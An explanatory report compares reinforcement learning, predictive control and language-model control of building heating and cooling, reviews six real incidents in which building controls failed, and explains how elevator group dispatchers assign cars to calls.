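Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, give a compact example from a house in Indiana. Their model is

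C × dT/dt = (Tm − T)/Rm + (Tout − T)/Rout + Qc + Qe

Here T is the indoor temperature, Tm the temperature of the building's heavy parts and Tout the outdoor temperature. Qc is heat from the heating system, and Qe is heat from the sun, people and appliances. Rm and Rout are measures of the structure's resistance to heat flow, and C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. From past data, the researchers estimated Rout at 2.04 °C per kilowatt and C at 6.5 kWh per degree. The house therefore loses about half a kilowatt for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and an extra kilowatt of heating for an hour warms it by about 0.15 °C.

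The controller's objective combined the price of electricity, a charge for the highest power draw and a discomfort penalty for each degree-hour away from the target temperature. The controller planned 24 hours ahead in hourly steps, so it could warm the house gradually before morning instead of using an inefficient backup heater.

Luo's program looked only 15 minutes ahead and could not make plans of that kind, but it did not need a physical model of each plant. Luo and colleagues cite the work of building and maintaining such models as a reason to use reinforcement learning.

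Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between reinforcement learning and predictive control "blurry", since many learning programs also build a model and plan with it. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) use the term reinforcement learning for a Google system that learned to control the temperature and airflow of a server floor within a few hours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without public evidence that it was not predictive control. The label matters less to a building owner than how much engineering the system needs and what happens when its predictions are wrong.

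### Trials in occupied buildings

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had involved a real building. The rest used simulators, where the sensors usually work and control errors don't make anyone uncomfortable.

The Indiana trial is one of the few to test both methods in the same occupied house. The predictive controller ran the heat pump's thermostat for about a month in early 2023, and the learning program did the same in early 2025. The researchers compared both with days when the thermostat followed the occupants' schedule.

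| | Occupants' schedule | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analyzed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, allowing for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also allowing for cooler rooms | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Estimated share of people who would be uncomfortable | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Estimated work to equip another house | – | 9 days | 6 days |

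The learning program saved more energy partly by letting the house get colder. Once Mulayim and colleagues allowed for that, its saving fell by more than half and the other method saved more, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant before or after the adjustment. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the learning program's 20.9% saving runs from 2.6% to about 38%.

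To make the learning program avoid discomfort, the researchers priced discomfort at $3 per degree-hour and electricity at $0.15 per kWh. At those prices, cooling the house by one degree for an hour should have been worthwhile only if it saved 20 kWh, around a quarter of what the house used on a cold day. But the discomfort price affected the program's decisions indirectly, because the program used it to adjust its own internal weights, usually once a day. Most of the values it was learning were still changing when the trial ended, and one had drifted until the program's model implied that sunshine cooled the house.

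The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning program. The first was on the second day, when the house was especially cold. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that hour. No controller could have prevented those two reports by tracking its target more closely, because the requested temperature was itself uncomfortable.

Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of reinforcement learning tests in homes published before this trial, 30 of them from one study in a Swiss demonstration building. That study reported energy savings of 26–32% without a loss of comfort. Mulayim and colleagues also describe a comparison in a commercial test building, where predictive control saved more than 50% and reinforcement learning 48%. Many of the failures in that comparison came from lost communication between computers, which simulations normally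 leave out, and not from the algorithms.

Trials in larger buildings have also produced some good results. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes one by Silvestri and colleagues in a building that uses its own structure to store and release heat. They trained a program in a simple simulation, then ran it in the building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled indoor temperature 68% better than the best set of rules they tried, without using more energy. In the simulation, the program had used 29% more energy than an ideal predictive controller, so further savings may have been possible.

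### Language models at the thermostat

Since 2023 researchers have also tried language models, which need no training on the particular building. The model receives readings and instructions as text and replies with setpoints. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested one in a rented office of 322 square meters in Yokohama, where an average of 18.6 people worked. The model received temperatures, past readings, the workers' locations and their comments on their comfort. Electricity use for heating and cooling fell by up to 47.92%, and comfort improved by up to 26.36%.

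Those are the best results, not averages, although the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for outdoor conditions and the number of people present. Several members of the team work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes air-conditioning equipment. The system only suggested setpoints to the people in the office, who could then change the thermostats or ignore a strange suggestion.

In a preliminary test, the researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C and a cooling target of 22 °C. Its answers called for more cooling in the room at 19 °C, three degrees below the target, than in the room at 23 °C. Only about 30% of the attempts ranked the rooms consistently. The team later found that asking the model to justify its answers from the data made them more stable. Newer models may well do better on such a test, but a controller that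 answers 288 times a day has many chances to make a rare mistake.

*ThermoLLM* (2026) reports that giving the model thermal images of the office did not significantly improve the balance between energy use and comfort.

The other language-model results that Sawada and colleagues cite came from simulations. In one simulated office, ChatGPT cut energy use by 16.8%, compared with 24.1% for reinforcement learning. In another simulated building, GPT-4 roughly matched reinforcement learning but did worse than predictive control. They also cite a predictive controller that cut heating and cooling energy by 40% over two months in a real office.

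Researchers disagree about how far along this work is. *ThermoLLM* calls control by language models "already highly feasible", partly because of the Yokohama trial. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies and judged none ready for industry to adopt. Only four included evidence from a pilot, and none reported sustained use in a working building. A system that worked in one office with people at the thermostats can fairly be called feasible, but that result does not show whether an owner should leave it running unattended for a year.

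Neubauer and colleagues see better near-term uses in jobs where a person can check the answer, such as searching equipment manuals for an operator or sorting out the inconsistent names that manufacturers give to sensors. Engineers have to match these names by hand in each building before any advanced controller can use the data, and that work often costs more than the energy the controller would save.

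## Failures of building controls that harmed people or services

Google's operators could return a data center to its old rules at any time. Most buildings lack such a quick fallback, and the people inside may not find out until the heating or cooling has stopped. Six incidents between 2016 and 2024 began with a faulty software update, a mistaken command, utilities using control their customers had agreed to give them, or attacks through the internet. None was caused by a learning program choosing a bad setpoint.

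### A faulty update

In December 2015 the thermostat maker Nest, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sent its customers' thermostats a software update over the internet, which The Register (2016) identified as version 5.1.3. In early January the batteries in some of the thermostats ran down and the heating stopped, in some homes in the middle of the night. Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers told the *New York Times* that the update had introduced a bug that "didn't show up for about two weeks". Companies often release an update to a small group first, but a trial of a few days would not have caught this bug.

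Nest did not say how many homes went cold and described its repair only in proportions. *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (Higginbotham, 2016) refers to "a select few people", while Green Building Advisor calls the number unknown. Nest sent out a second update automatically, which a spokesman quoted in eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016) expected to help the "vast majority" of affected customers. Digital Trends put the share at 99.5%. The remaining 0.5% would be 50 thermostats if 10,000 had failed, or 1,000 if 200,000 had.

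Some owners had to restore their heat themselves. One wrote on Nest's forum that he woke to a dark thermostat and had to plug it into a computer until it had enough charge for him to operate it manually.

Engineers would normally call a thermostat fail-safe if a loss of power turns the burner off, because a burner stuck on can overheat a house. But a burner that stays off in winter can also do harm. Green Building Advisor mentions the danger to older or ill people, and to second homes where pipes could freeze and burst unnoticed. A cheap mechanical thermostat, wired in parallel with the first and set to about 7 °C, would start the burner if the house got that cold, however the first one failed.

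### A mistaken command

On October 14, 2023, a cooling failure at a Singapore data center shut down computers belonging to the banks DBS and Citibank. Equinix, which runs the site, blamed a contractor. According to Nanyang Technological University's *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*, the contractor's error produced an incorrect signal that closed the valves controlling the reserve chilled-water tanks, so less cold water reached the cooling system. FinTech Futures' *MAS orders DBS Bank and Citibank to investigate banking services disruption* adds that this happened during a planned upgrade.

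Nothing in this account suggests that the valves were faulty. A valve closes whether the signal is correct or mistaken, so protection has to come from elsewhere, such as an interlock that blocks the command while the servers are running.

The banks' regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), described the consequences in a statement to parliament, published by Mondo Visione as *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023). Between 2:54 p.m. and 4:47 a.m. the next day, up to 810,000 attempts to reach the two banks' digital services failed. About 2.5 million payments and ATM transactions could not go through. DBS reopened branches for four hours that evening, and customers with cash or an account elsewhere could still pay.

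Both banks immediately switched to their backup data centers, but neither could recover fully there because DBS had misconfigured its network and Citibank had connection problems. These faults were unrelated to cooling, and either may have existed for some time without causing harm, since a fault in a backup matters only when the main system is down. The banks had rehearsed the switch every year, but the rehearsals had not exposed the faults.

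MAS requires a bank to be able to restore critical systems within four hours and allows no more than four hours of unplanned downtime in any twelve months. Citibank's services began to return at 7:05 p.m., a little over four hours after 2:54 p.m., and DBS's at 8:21 p.m., after nearly five and a half hours. Full recovery took until the early hours of the morning. MAS found that both banks had failed to meet its requirements.

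DBS had by then suffered five disruptions in eight months. MAS barred it from making non-essential computer changes and starting new business ventures for six months, and from reducing its branches and cash machines until its repairs had progressed. The maximum fine was only S$100,000, although a new law was about to raise it to S$1 million. MAS had imposed a far heavier penalty in May 2023, when it made DBS hold about S$1.6 billion in additional capital after previous outages. All these penalties applied to the banks. MAS does not supervise data centers, and expects banks to write its requirements into their data center contracts.

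### Thermostats that a utility can adjust

Hot afternoons strain a power grid because many air conditioners run at once. In a demand response program, customers agree to let a utility or its contractor raise their thermostat settings for a few hours at such times, usually in return for money. Their air conditioners then use less power, and their houses get warmer.

In June 2021 the Texas grid operator asked residents to save electricity during a hot week. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) describes a Galveston family whose house became uncomfortably hot. The family checked the thermostat's activity log and found that the utility had started a "saving event". EnergyHub ran the program and could raise setpoints by up to 4 °F (about 2 °C). The local utility, CenterPoint Energy, told the station that it had run a test from 2 to 5 p.m. on June 16,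 as it did twice a year, so some of the changes that Texans took for an emergency measure may have been part of that test.

Households could end their part in a conservation event by resetting the thermostat, but the complaint was that people did not know this. A Houston family whose thermostat had come with a home security package "woke up sweating" with it at 78 °F (26 °C), according to local television coverage cited by Mulder (2021) in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*. Mulder checked a television host's claim that power companies changed thermostat settings without permission and rated it false because every customer had accepted the terms. Chuck DeVore of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a critic of the programs, accepted that customers had generally given permission but said that few people read the small print. Customers could therefore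 have agreed to the changes without knowing how to undo them.

The main argument for the programs is cost. San Antonio's utility had about 150,000 thermostats in its program and could save 128 megawatts by adjusting them all, or about 0.85 kilowatts per thermostat. The total is as much as a small power plant produces. At $85 for each customer who enrolled, the utility paid around $100 per kilowatt, not counting the cost of running the program. EnergyHub's *Let's talk about Texas* says that the state values each kilowatt of avoided demand at $80 a year, so the payment could pay for itself in little more than a year. EnergyHub, which wants larger payments for such programs, argues that they also keep the grid running. Karen Rogers, of the Galveston family, doubted the benefit because her air conditioner had to work harder afterward to cool the house down again. The program can still help the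 grid if that extra use comes after the hours of highest demand.

On August 30, 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for hours when a power plant outage in Pueblo coincided with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C). The customers belonged to a voluntary program that paid $100 on enrollment and $25 a year. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes one customer who found his thermostat fixed at 78 or 79 °F. He had overridden the settings during earlier energy events, but this time he couldn't. Customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). A setting of 79 °F doesn't explain those readings by itself, so in some houses the air conditioning may have been too weak for the weather, or the setting may have been different.

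Xcel's Emmett Romine said that customers had chosen to join, and that this was the first time in the program's six years that they could not override it. That rarity is a reason for leniency, but it also explains customers' surprise, since six years of working overrides had given them good reason to expect another. The utility has the most reason to block overrides in an emergency, because more households use them on hotter days and a blackout would turn off everyone's air conditioning. Romine called participation "very, very helpful" but did not say how much power the lock had saved, so it is hard to tell whether it prevented a blackout. Releasing the lock above a set indoor temperature would have protected people in the hottest houses with little effect on the rest of the program.

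### Attacks on heating controls

In autumn 2016, two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, in eastern Finland, lost their heat and hot water in below-freezing weather. A flood of bogus internet traffic kept restarting the computers that controlled the heating. OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016) says that ventilation failed too, and that the property manager, Valtia, could not reach the controllers remotely. Valtia's chief executive estimated that the attack had lasted from late October to November 3. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) reports a shorter outage, from November 3 to 4.

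Viestintävirasto, Finland's communications regulator, concluded in *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017) that the attackers were using the controllers to attack a target abroad rather than to disrupt the heating, and that the controllers could not cope with the extra traffic. The report also mentions press reports that criminals had broken into the cooling systems of Finnish ice rinks earlier in 2016 and used them to send text messages to premium-rate numbers.

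The heating could be run manually, but someone had to go to the buildings to do it. A technician disconnected the controllers from the internet until Valtia could filter out the traffic, and according to Nextgov the company switched the systems to manual and put them behind firewalls. Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* explains that the regular maintenance staff had not recognized the problem because they had little or no training in network attacks. One technician can restore heating in two buildings, but a company with two hundred affected buildings would have had to leave most of them without heat for longer.

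Many Finns asked why the heating needed an internet connection at all, according to ITPro's *DDoS attacks leave Finland housing without heating*. The connection lets a manager see a fault early and correct it without a visit. But a controller that uses the internet only for reporting should be able to keep heating without it. The one in Lappeenranta did not keep heating, because the same computer handled both the internet traffic and the heating.

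The attack on Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024 was much larger. Malware disrupted Lvivteploenergo, a company that supplies heat to apartment buildings from central plants. According to CyberScoop, the security company Dragos said that more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for two days. Ukraine's security service told The Record that the attack affected more than 600 households and that services were quickly restored. SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City's Residents Without Heating* says that the repair took almost two days.

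Dragos's count of 600 buildings fits the local reports better than the security service's count of 600 households. Local media placed the outage in Sykhiv, a district of around 100,000 people. If the whole district had lost heat, 600 buildings would mean about 170 people in each, which is plausible for large apartment blocks. Six hundred households would be perhaps 1,500 people. The security service has a reason to play down an enemy's success, and Dragos, which sells protection, has a reason to stress the danger, but Dragos had received information about the attack from a unit of that same security service.

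Residents of a building on district heating have no boiler of their own to start by hand, so any manual fallback has to be at the heating company. A single failure there can also affect hundreds of buildings at once.

### What safety devices and rules cover

A boiler has protections that do not depend on its controller, so they work even during a software fault or an attack. A high-limit switch cuts off the burner if the water gets too hot, and a relief valve opens if the pressure rises too far. But these only prevent too much heat or pressure, and all six incidents involved too little heating or cooling.

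Building codes apply mostly at construction. They set requirements for equipment, and many also call for commissioning, in which engineers test the installed systems and their control sequences before the owner takes over. The changes that caused these incidents all came later. Nest's update reached houses that people had lived in for years, and the contractor in Singapore was upgrading a working data center. Periodic inspections would not have helped much either, because Nest's bug took only two weeks to appear.

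The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of connected devices to deal with security flaws after a product goes on sale, though most of its duties apply only from December 2027. The act would apply to poorly protected heating controllers like those in Lappeenranta, but it barely addresses a utility's use of a thermostat in ways the contract allows.

Finland's regulator, Viestintävirasto, searches the country's networks for unprotected automation systems and tells the owners. Metropolitan.fi's *Over 2,000 unprotected building automation systems found in Finland* reports that the regulator found more than 2,000 in 2018, most of them in buildings, about as many as in earlier years. Owners may have fixed some systems and installed others just as exposed, or many may have ignored the warning. Viestintävirasto lists poor management of purchasing among the five main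 threats to organizations, because they buy devices, software and services from different suppliers and treat security and responsibility as secondary.

### Who has to be told

No general rule requires building owners to report control failures, though some duties cover particular products or industries. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, but a utility's decision to lock a thermostat is not a product defect. European Union rules adopted in 2016 made operators of essential services, such as energy and banking, report serious security incidents to national authorities. A 2022 law added district heating companies and data centers, but neither law covers ordinary apartment buildings.

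The Singapore outage has by far the most detailed public account of the six because it stopped bank services. MAS could demand an investigation from DBS and Citibank and regular reports on their critical systems afterward. If the same valves had cut off cooling to a retailer's computers, MAS would have had no reason to investigate. Members of Singapore's parliament asked about this gap, including whether companies that provide essential digital services should have to keep minimal services running during disruptions. The government said it was studying how to make data centers more resilient (Ministry of Communications and Information [MCI], 2023).

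Finnish telecom companies must report significant disruptions to the regulator, Viestintävirasto. It received reports of 151 in 2016 and counted about 20 of them as the most serious and widespread. From these reports, it found that broken equipment was the most common cause, more than twice as common as power cuts or software faults. Without similar reports, nobody can rank the causes of heating-control failures in Finland, or probably anywhere else. Crowe and colleagues' count of building faults does not record whether anyone was harmed.

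Without such reports, news coverage largely determines which failures become known. The *New York Times* was the first to report the Nest thermostat fault, which had affected one of its own writers, Nick Bilton. Colorado's lockout affected 22,000 customers on the same afternoon, and dozens complained on social media. A failure in one nursing home might do more harm than either but be reported only to the maintenance contractor. The six incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often building controls fail, and they probably overrepresent failures that affect many homes at once.

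The head of Fidelix, which made the Lappeenranta controllers, told the Finnish press that there had been dozens of similar cases. He said that in some cases nobody understood why the equipment was misbehaving, and in others the attack ended before the building cooled down, so the residents never noticed. His remarks, quoted in a rough translation on the blog ePanorama, are weak evidence, but he had little to gain from exaggerating the problems of his own equipment.

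## How a group of elevators decides which car answers a call

When an elevator dispatcher chooses a car that helps one passenger, it often makes another wait longer. In most buildings, it also has to choose the car before passengers have selected their destination floors.

### From one car to several

A single car normally follows a rule called collective operation. It answers every call in its direction of travel, in floor order, then reverses and answers the calls in the other direction. If a car is going down from floor 9 and people at floors 7 and 5 also want to go down, it stops at 7 first, even if the person at 5 pressed the button earlier. Someone at floor 4 who wants to go up waits until the car comes back up. Barney's *The History of Lift Traffic Control* describes an even simpler control for buildings of up to four floors, in which nobody on a landing can register a call while the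 car is in use.

A dispatcher with several cars has to divide the calls among them. Any car can take any call, so four cars and five calls give 4^5, or 1,024, possible assignments, and ten calls give more than a million. Peters notes that a dispatcher may not have time to test them all. Some dispatchers therefore use a genetic algorithm, which starts with a few random assignments, simulates each one, then combines and alters the best until time runs out.

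Even software that checked every possible assignment would have incomplete information. A call button does not show how many people are waiting or which floors they want, and the best assignment may change when someone else arrives ten seconds later.

### Four rules for one call

Peters gives an example with three cars and a new call to go down from floor 7. Car A is 15 meters away, car B 10 meters and car C 5 meters. Under the nearest-car rule, the dispatcher sends car C if it has room to slow down.

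The estimated-time-of-arrival rule compares arrival times instead of distances. Car A would need 15 seconds to travel to floor 7 and another 10 to stop at floor 8 on the way, for a total of 25 seconds. Car B would take 10 seconds and car C would take 5, so car C still gets the call.

Suppose a passenger in car B is getting out at floor 7. Some dispatchers subtract a bonus, here 10 seconds, from the time of a car already due to stop there. Car B's adjusted time is then 0 seconds, lower than car C's 5, so car B gets the call. The new passenger waits five seconds longer, but car C avoids a stop. Peters considers this a good strategy when the elevators are busy, because fewer stops let them carry more people.

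None of these rules counts the delay to passengers already on board. The elevator maker ThyssenKrupp developed a rule that does. *ETD Algorithm with Destination Dispatch and Booster Options* (Smith and Peters, 2002) applies it to almost the same scene. The new passenger wants to go to floor 2, a ride of 25 seconds without stops, and each extra stop takes 10 seconds.

- Car A has one rider, who gets out at floor 8 before the new passenger boards. The new passenger waits 25 seconds and rides for 25, for a total of 50.
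- Car B has one rider, going to floor 6. The new passenger waits 10 seconds and rides for 35, and the other rider loses 10, for a total of 55.
- Car C has eight riders going to floor 1. The new passenger would arrive after only 30 seconds, but each of the eight would lose 20, for a total of 190.

| Rule | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest car | 15 m | 10 m | 5 m | C |
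| Estimated time of arrival | 25 s | 10 s | 5 s | C |
| Same, with a bonus for a planned stop | 25 s | 0 s | 5 s | B |
| Journey time plus delay to others | 50 s | 55 s | 190 s | A |

The last rule sends the farthest car. The new passenger reaches floor 2 twenty seconds later than in car C, but the eight riders together save 160 seconds. Barney argues that most dispatching involves trade-offs like this one. Once engineers have removed obvious waste, such as full cars stopping for people who can't get in, a shorter wait for one passenger means a longer wait for another.

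### Entering the floor before boarding

Call buttons work worst in the morning rush, because forty people waiting in a lobby produce the same single call as one person, and the dispatcher sends one car. While that car stands with its doors open, nobody can register another call, and other cars may sit idle upstairs. A common remedy is to send idle cars to the lobby automatically at busy times.

Destination control gives the dispatcher more information, because each passenger enters a floor on a panel at the landing. A display then shows them which car to take. Leo Port, an engineer in Sydney, proposed the idea in 1961, but the electrical relays of the time could only assign floors to cars in a fixed way. According to Smith and Peters, destination control became generally available with a system that Schindler introduced around 1990, when computers could choose a car for each passenger.

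Destination control saves time by putting people who are going to the same floor in the same car. Suppose twenty people in the lobby fill two cars and want to go to ten floors, two to each. If each car takes one person for each floor, both cars make ten stops. If the dispatcher groups people by floor, each car makes five, which saves 50 seconds a trip at 10 seconds a stop. Peters, in *Understanding the Benefits and Limitations of Destination Dispatch*, simulated a morning rush in which a system with ordinary buttons was overloaded at about 95 people every five minutes, while destination control still worked comfortably at more than 110. Either system was good enough at 80 people.

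At lunchtime people travel both up and down, and fewer of them share a journey. Peters found little difference between the two systems in that traffic. Vanderhoven found destination control clearly worse when he simulated lunchtime in a planned building in Nottingham, England, for *Lift Traffic Analysis for a Proposed Inner-City Development*. Queues stopped clearing when 68 people arrived every five minutes, compared with 91 under the estimated-time-of-arrival rule. The average wait was 33.2 seconds instead of 22.7, although the average total journey was only four seconds longer.

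Vanderhoven attributes the result to reassignment. With ordinary buttons, the dispatcher can give a call to a different car until the first one starts to slow down for it. With destination control, the passenger is already waiting at the announced car's door, so the choice is final even if somebody delays that car by holding its doors open on another floor. In Japan, dispatchers don't reassign calls even with ordinary buttons, because people expect the system to announce the car immediately.

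Passengers also can no longer take the first car that arrives, so someone may watch a half-empty car leave while waiting for another. In a morning rush that person will usually still arrive sooner, because the assigned car makes fewer stops. Where the cars have no floor buttons, a passenger who changes their mind on the way has to get out and register again. Peters expects office workers to learn the system within a few days but warns of confusion in hotels, where many guests are using it for the first time.

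One compromise is to put destination panels in the lobby, where grouping helps most, and keep ordinary buttons upstairs, where reassignment helps more. Smith and Peters consider this the best value for most buildings with rush hours. They also warn owners not to install fewer elevators because of the morning results, since there would be too few at lunchtime. The warning undercut the easiest sales argument for the system, which Smith's employer, ThyssenKrupp, was selling.

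### Dispatchers that learn

*Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, a mid-1990s paper by Crites and Barto, describes a dispatcher trained on a simulated ten-story building with four cars. A separate learning program controlled each car and decided whether to stop at the next floor or continue past it. Fixed constraints prevented the worst choices, such as carrying a rider past their floor. All four programs received the same penalty, based on the square of each passenger's waiting time. They had to learn to work together without direct information about one another's choices.

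Training took 60,000 hours of simulated afternoon rush, which a computer ran in four days. At one hour of afternoon rush a day, the same training in a real building would have taken more than 160 years.

The trained programs achieved an average wait of 14.7 seconds, 31% shorter than the 21.4 seconds under a rule similar to those in many working elevators. The best rival averaged 15.1 seconds, but it used the exact length of every queue, which a real system does not have. A version that had to estimate the queues averaged 15.8 seconds, and the trained programs' wait was 7% shorter than that. *Marginalizing Out Future Passengers in Group Elevator Control* (Nikovski and Brand, 2012, first presented in 2003) calls the approach completely impractical for commercial use and puts its improvement over much faster methods at only 2.65%, a figure based on the rival that had exact queue lengths.

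Nikovski and Brand, who worked for the elevator maker Mitsubishi Electric, were promoting their own method, but they were right that Crites and Barto had trained their programs for only one kind of traffic. The programs still performed better than their rivals when Crites and Barto added some upward passengers without retraining, but nobody had shown that the programs could handle a morning rush.

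More recently, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, built a simulation from button presses they collected in June 2023 from six elevators serving fifteen floors at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They had to estimate how many people each press represented. Their learning dispatcher saved about two seconds per passenger, or 10%, compared with ThyssenKrupp's rule.

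Most of that gain came from letting the program send more than one car to the same call. When it could send only one, it did only slightly better than the rule. Sending two shortened waits but used more energy, and the researchers had set the penalty for a moving car no higher than the penalty for one waiting passenger. The rule also appears to have assigned each call permanently in this simulation, whereas the commercial version can reassign calls from ordinary buttons. The 10% is therefore a less impressive measure of learning. But the program still beat the rule, and sent fewer extra cars, when the researchers made each group of passengers up to twice as large.

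Another version made a separate yes-or-no decision for each car. Sometimes all six decisions were no, so no car answered the call, despite a heavy penalty for that mistake. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet have not tried either version in the building itself.

Nikovski and Brand, researchers at Mitsubishi, concentrated on people who have not yet pressed a button. Suppose one car is standing in the lobby during the morning rush when somebody upstairs calls. Sending that car may give the caller the shortest wait, but a crowd can then gather in the lobby with no car. Their method uses the average rate of arrivals to estimate how much waiting this would cause. They report that it typically cut waits by 5% to 55% in morning traffic.

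*Transformer Networks for Predictive Group Elevator Control* (Zhang, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts individual arrivals. Sensors follow people along a corridor, and a neural network estimates how likely each is to be heading for the elevator. In a simulated building with eight floors and three cars, the average wait at the end of the day fell from 18.1 to 15.3 seconds. Perfect knowledge of arrivals in the next ten seconds would have reduced it to 13.2 seconds. In light traffic, when spare cars were available to send early, the method cut the wait by around half.

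The people in this trial were simulated too, and were probably easier to predict than real people, who stop to talk or go back for a coat. The researchers assumed that everybody walked at the same speed by the shortest route. A wrong prediction sends a car to an empty landing and can leave another part of the building without one, so the program ignored anyone whose estimated chance of wanting the elevator was below 20%.

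Barney doubts that such methods are worth their complexity. She quotes the elevator researcher Bruce Powell, who concluded in 2001 that neural networks improved dispatching only slightly, not enough to justify the extra work of building them. She also questions whether the technicians who install and service elevators would understand such methods well enough to adjust them correctly.

### Bunching, overload and false calls

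Elevators bunch together much as buses do. When a car falls behind, more people are waiting for it, so it makes more stops and falls further behind. The car following it has fewer people to pick up and catches up. If four cars each take two minutes for a round trip and are evenly spaced, one reaches the lobby every 30 seconds and the average wait is 15 seconds. If they travel together, they arrive every two minutes and the average wait is a minute. Peters warns that a remedy for bunching in one kind of traffic can make another kind worse.

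A group of elevators becomes saturated when people arrive faster than the cars can carry them. If 110 people arrive every five minutes and the cars can carry 95, the queue grows by 90 people in half an hour, whatever order the cars answer calls in. Trying to answer every call quickly can then be self-defeating, because each extra stop reduces the number of people the cars can carry. For the evening rush, Peters describes a strategy that divides the building into zones and sends a car to the top of each zone in turn. Some people wait longer for a car to reach their zone, but each trip has fewer stops and the group carries more people.

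Passengers also give the dispatcher false information. They press both the up and down buttons, or get tired of waiting for a car going down and board one going up. The dispatcher then sends a car to a landing where nobody is waiting. With destination control, an impatient passenger can register the same trip many times so that the queue looks longer and a car comes sooner. *Analysis of Elevator Performance and Passenger Demand with Destination Control* (Peters and Smith, 2008) describes a case from the records of a North American high-rise in which somebody registered 29 calls to the same floor, but the weight sensor detected only one person boarding. The dispatcher had marked most of those calls as false.

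The software can undercount waiting passengers at least as easily as it can overcount them. If a group of friends arrives and only one of them enters a destination floor, the software may send a car without room for all of them. Many traffic models assume that people arrive singly, but INFORMS (2017), an association of operations researchers, reports that groups averaged about 1.7 people in measurements taken during the boarding of a cruise ship.

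### Long waits behind a good average

The average wait can fall even as a few passengers wait longer. Two waits of 30 seconds average 30 seconds, while waits of 5 and 50 seconds average 27.5. A dispatcher built to minimize the average wait would choose the second pair. One built to minimize the sum of the squared waits would choose the first, because its squares add up to 1,800 rather than 2,525.

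Crites and Barto chose squared waits for this reason, but squaring did not prevent the problem entirely. When they added a little upward traffic, the average wait was 16.9 seconds under their learning dispatcher and 17.9 seconds under one of the rival methods. Yet 1.40% of passengers waited more than a minute under the learning dispatcher, compared with 0.50% under the rival. The learning dispatcher still did slightly better on its objective, the sum of squared waits.

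A more direct remedy is to add a separate penalty for long waits. Barney gives an example of a rule that adds no penalty to a car's score if the expected wait is within a limit, and otherwise adds 300 plus 10 for every second over it. With a limit of 60 seconds, a wait of 70 would add 400, which is enough to rule out that car unless every other choice is also very bad. Other dispatchers give a call more weight as it gets older. Both methods make some people wait a little longer when they would otherwise have had a car almost immediately.

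### Simulated and real performance

Simulation is the main way to compare dispatchers, because an owner can't easily run two of them on the same morning with the same passengers. But suppliers' simulations often rest on different assumptions even when the stated inputs match. Simulations also assume that passengers follow instructions, elevators run perfectly and no message between computers gets lost. Peters, who develops elevator simulation software himself, warns that clients take a risk if they rely on a supplier's claims without checks on working installations. He reports that clients often complain of poor service despite good statistics, and advises consultants to use a generic model unless the supplier gives open access to data from existing buildings.

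The best evidence on the other side comes from the high-rise with the 29 false calls. ThyssenKrupp's new system there logged every call and car movement, and Peters and Smith found that the logged journey times closely matched a simulation. But they ran the simulation with the passenger traffic they had just measured. The match therefore supports the model of how the cars move, but it doesn't show that a designer can predict who will use a building before it opens. The comparison with the old elevators is weaker still, because the researchers simulated the old system instead of measuring it. The new system also had faster equipment, so its dispatcher accounts for only part of the improvement. Both researchers had a commercial interest in the result, Smith through the elevators and Peters through the simulator.

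The logs also helped with maintenance. An unusually long wait nearly always meant something was wrong, and engineers could replay the minutes before it to find the fault.

### When a bad choice costs more than time

Because the safety chain works separately from the dispatcher, a poor choice of car normally causes only a longer wait or a slower ride. Ten extra seconds on each of 5,000 rides a day adds up to about 14 hours, but hardly anyone is delayed enough to be harmed. Most people can also press again, take another car or use the stairs.

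Peters recommends that in an evacuation where it is safe to use the elevators, the dispatcher aim to move as many people as possible, as well as or instead of the usual objective of keeping waits short. A dispatcher trained only on ordinary days has no data on evacuations. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet accept that their dispatcher would need separate rules for a fire, and even for a single elevator out of service.

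Most dispatchers use weight to detect a full car, but a hospital bed takes up far more space than its weight suggests. A car carrying a patient in a bed may therefore keep stopping for people who can't fit in. The delay is a nuisance during a routine transfer, but it could harm a patient on the way to emergency surgery. Peters suggests using sensors that measure occupied space instead.

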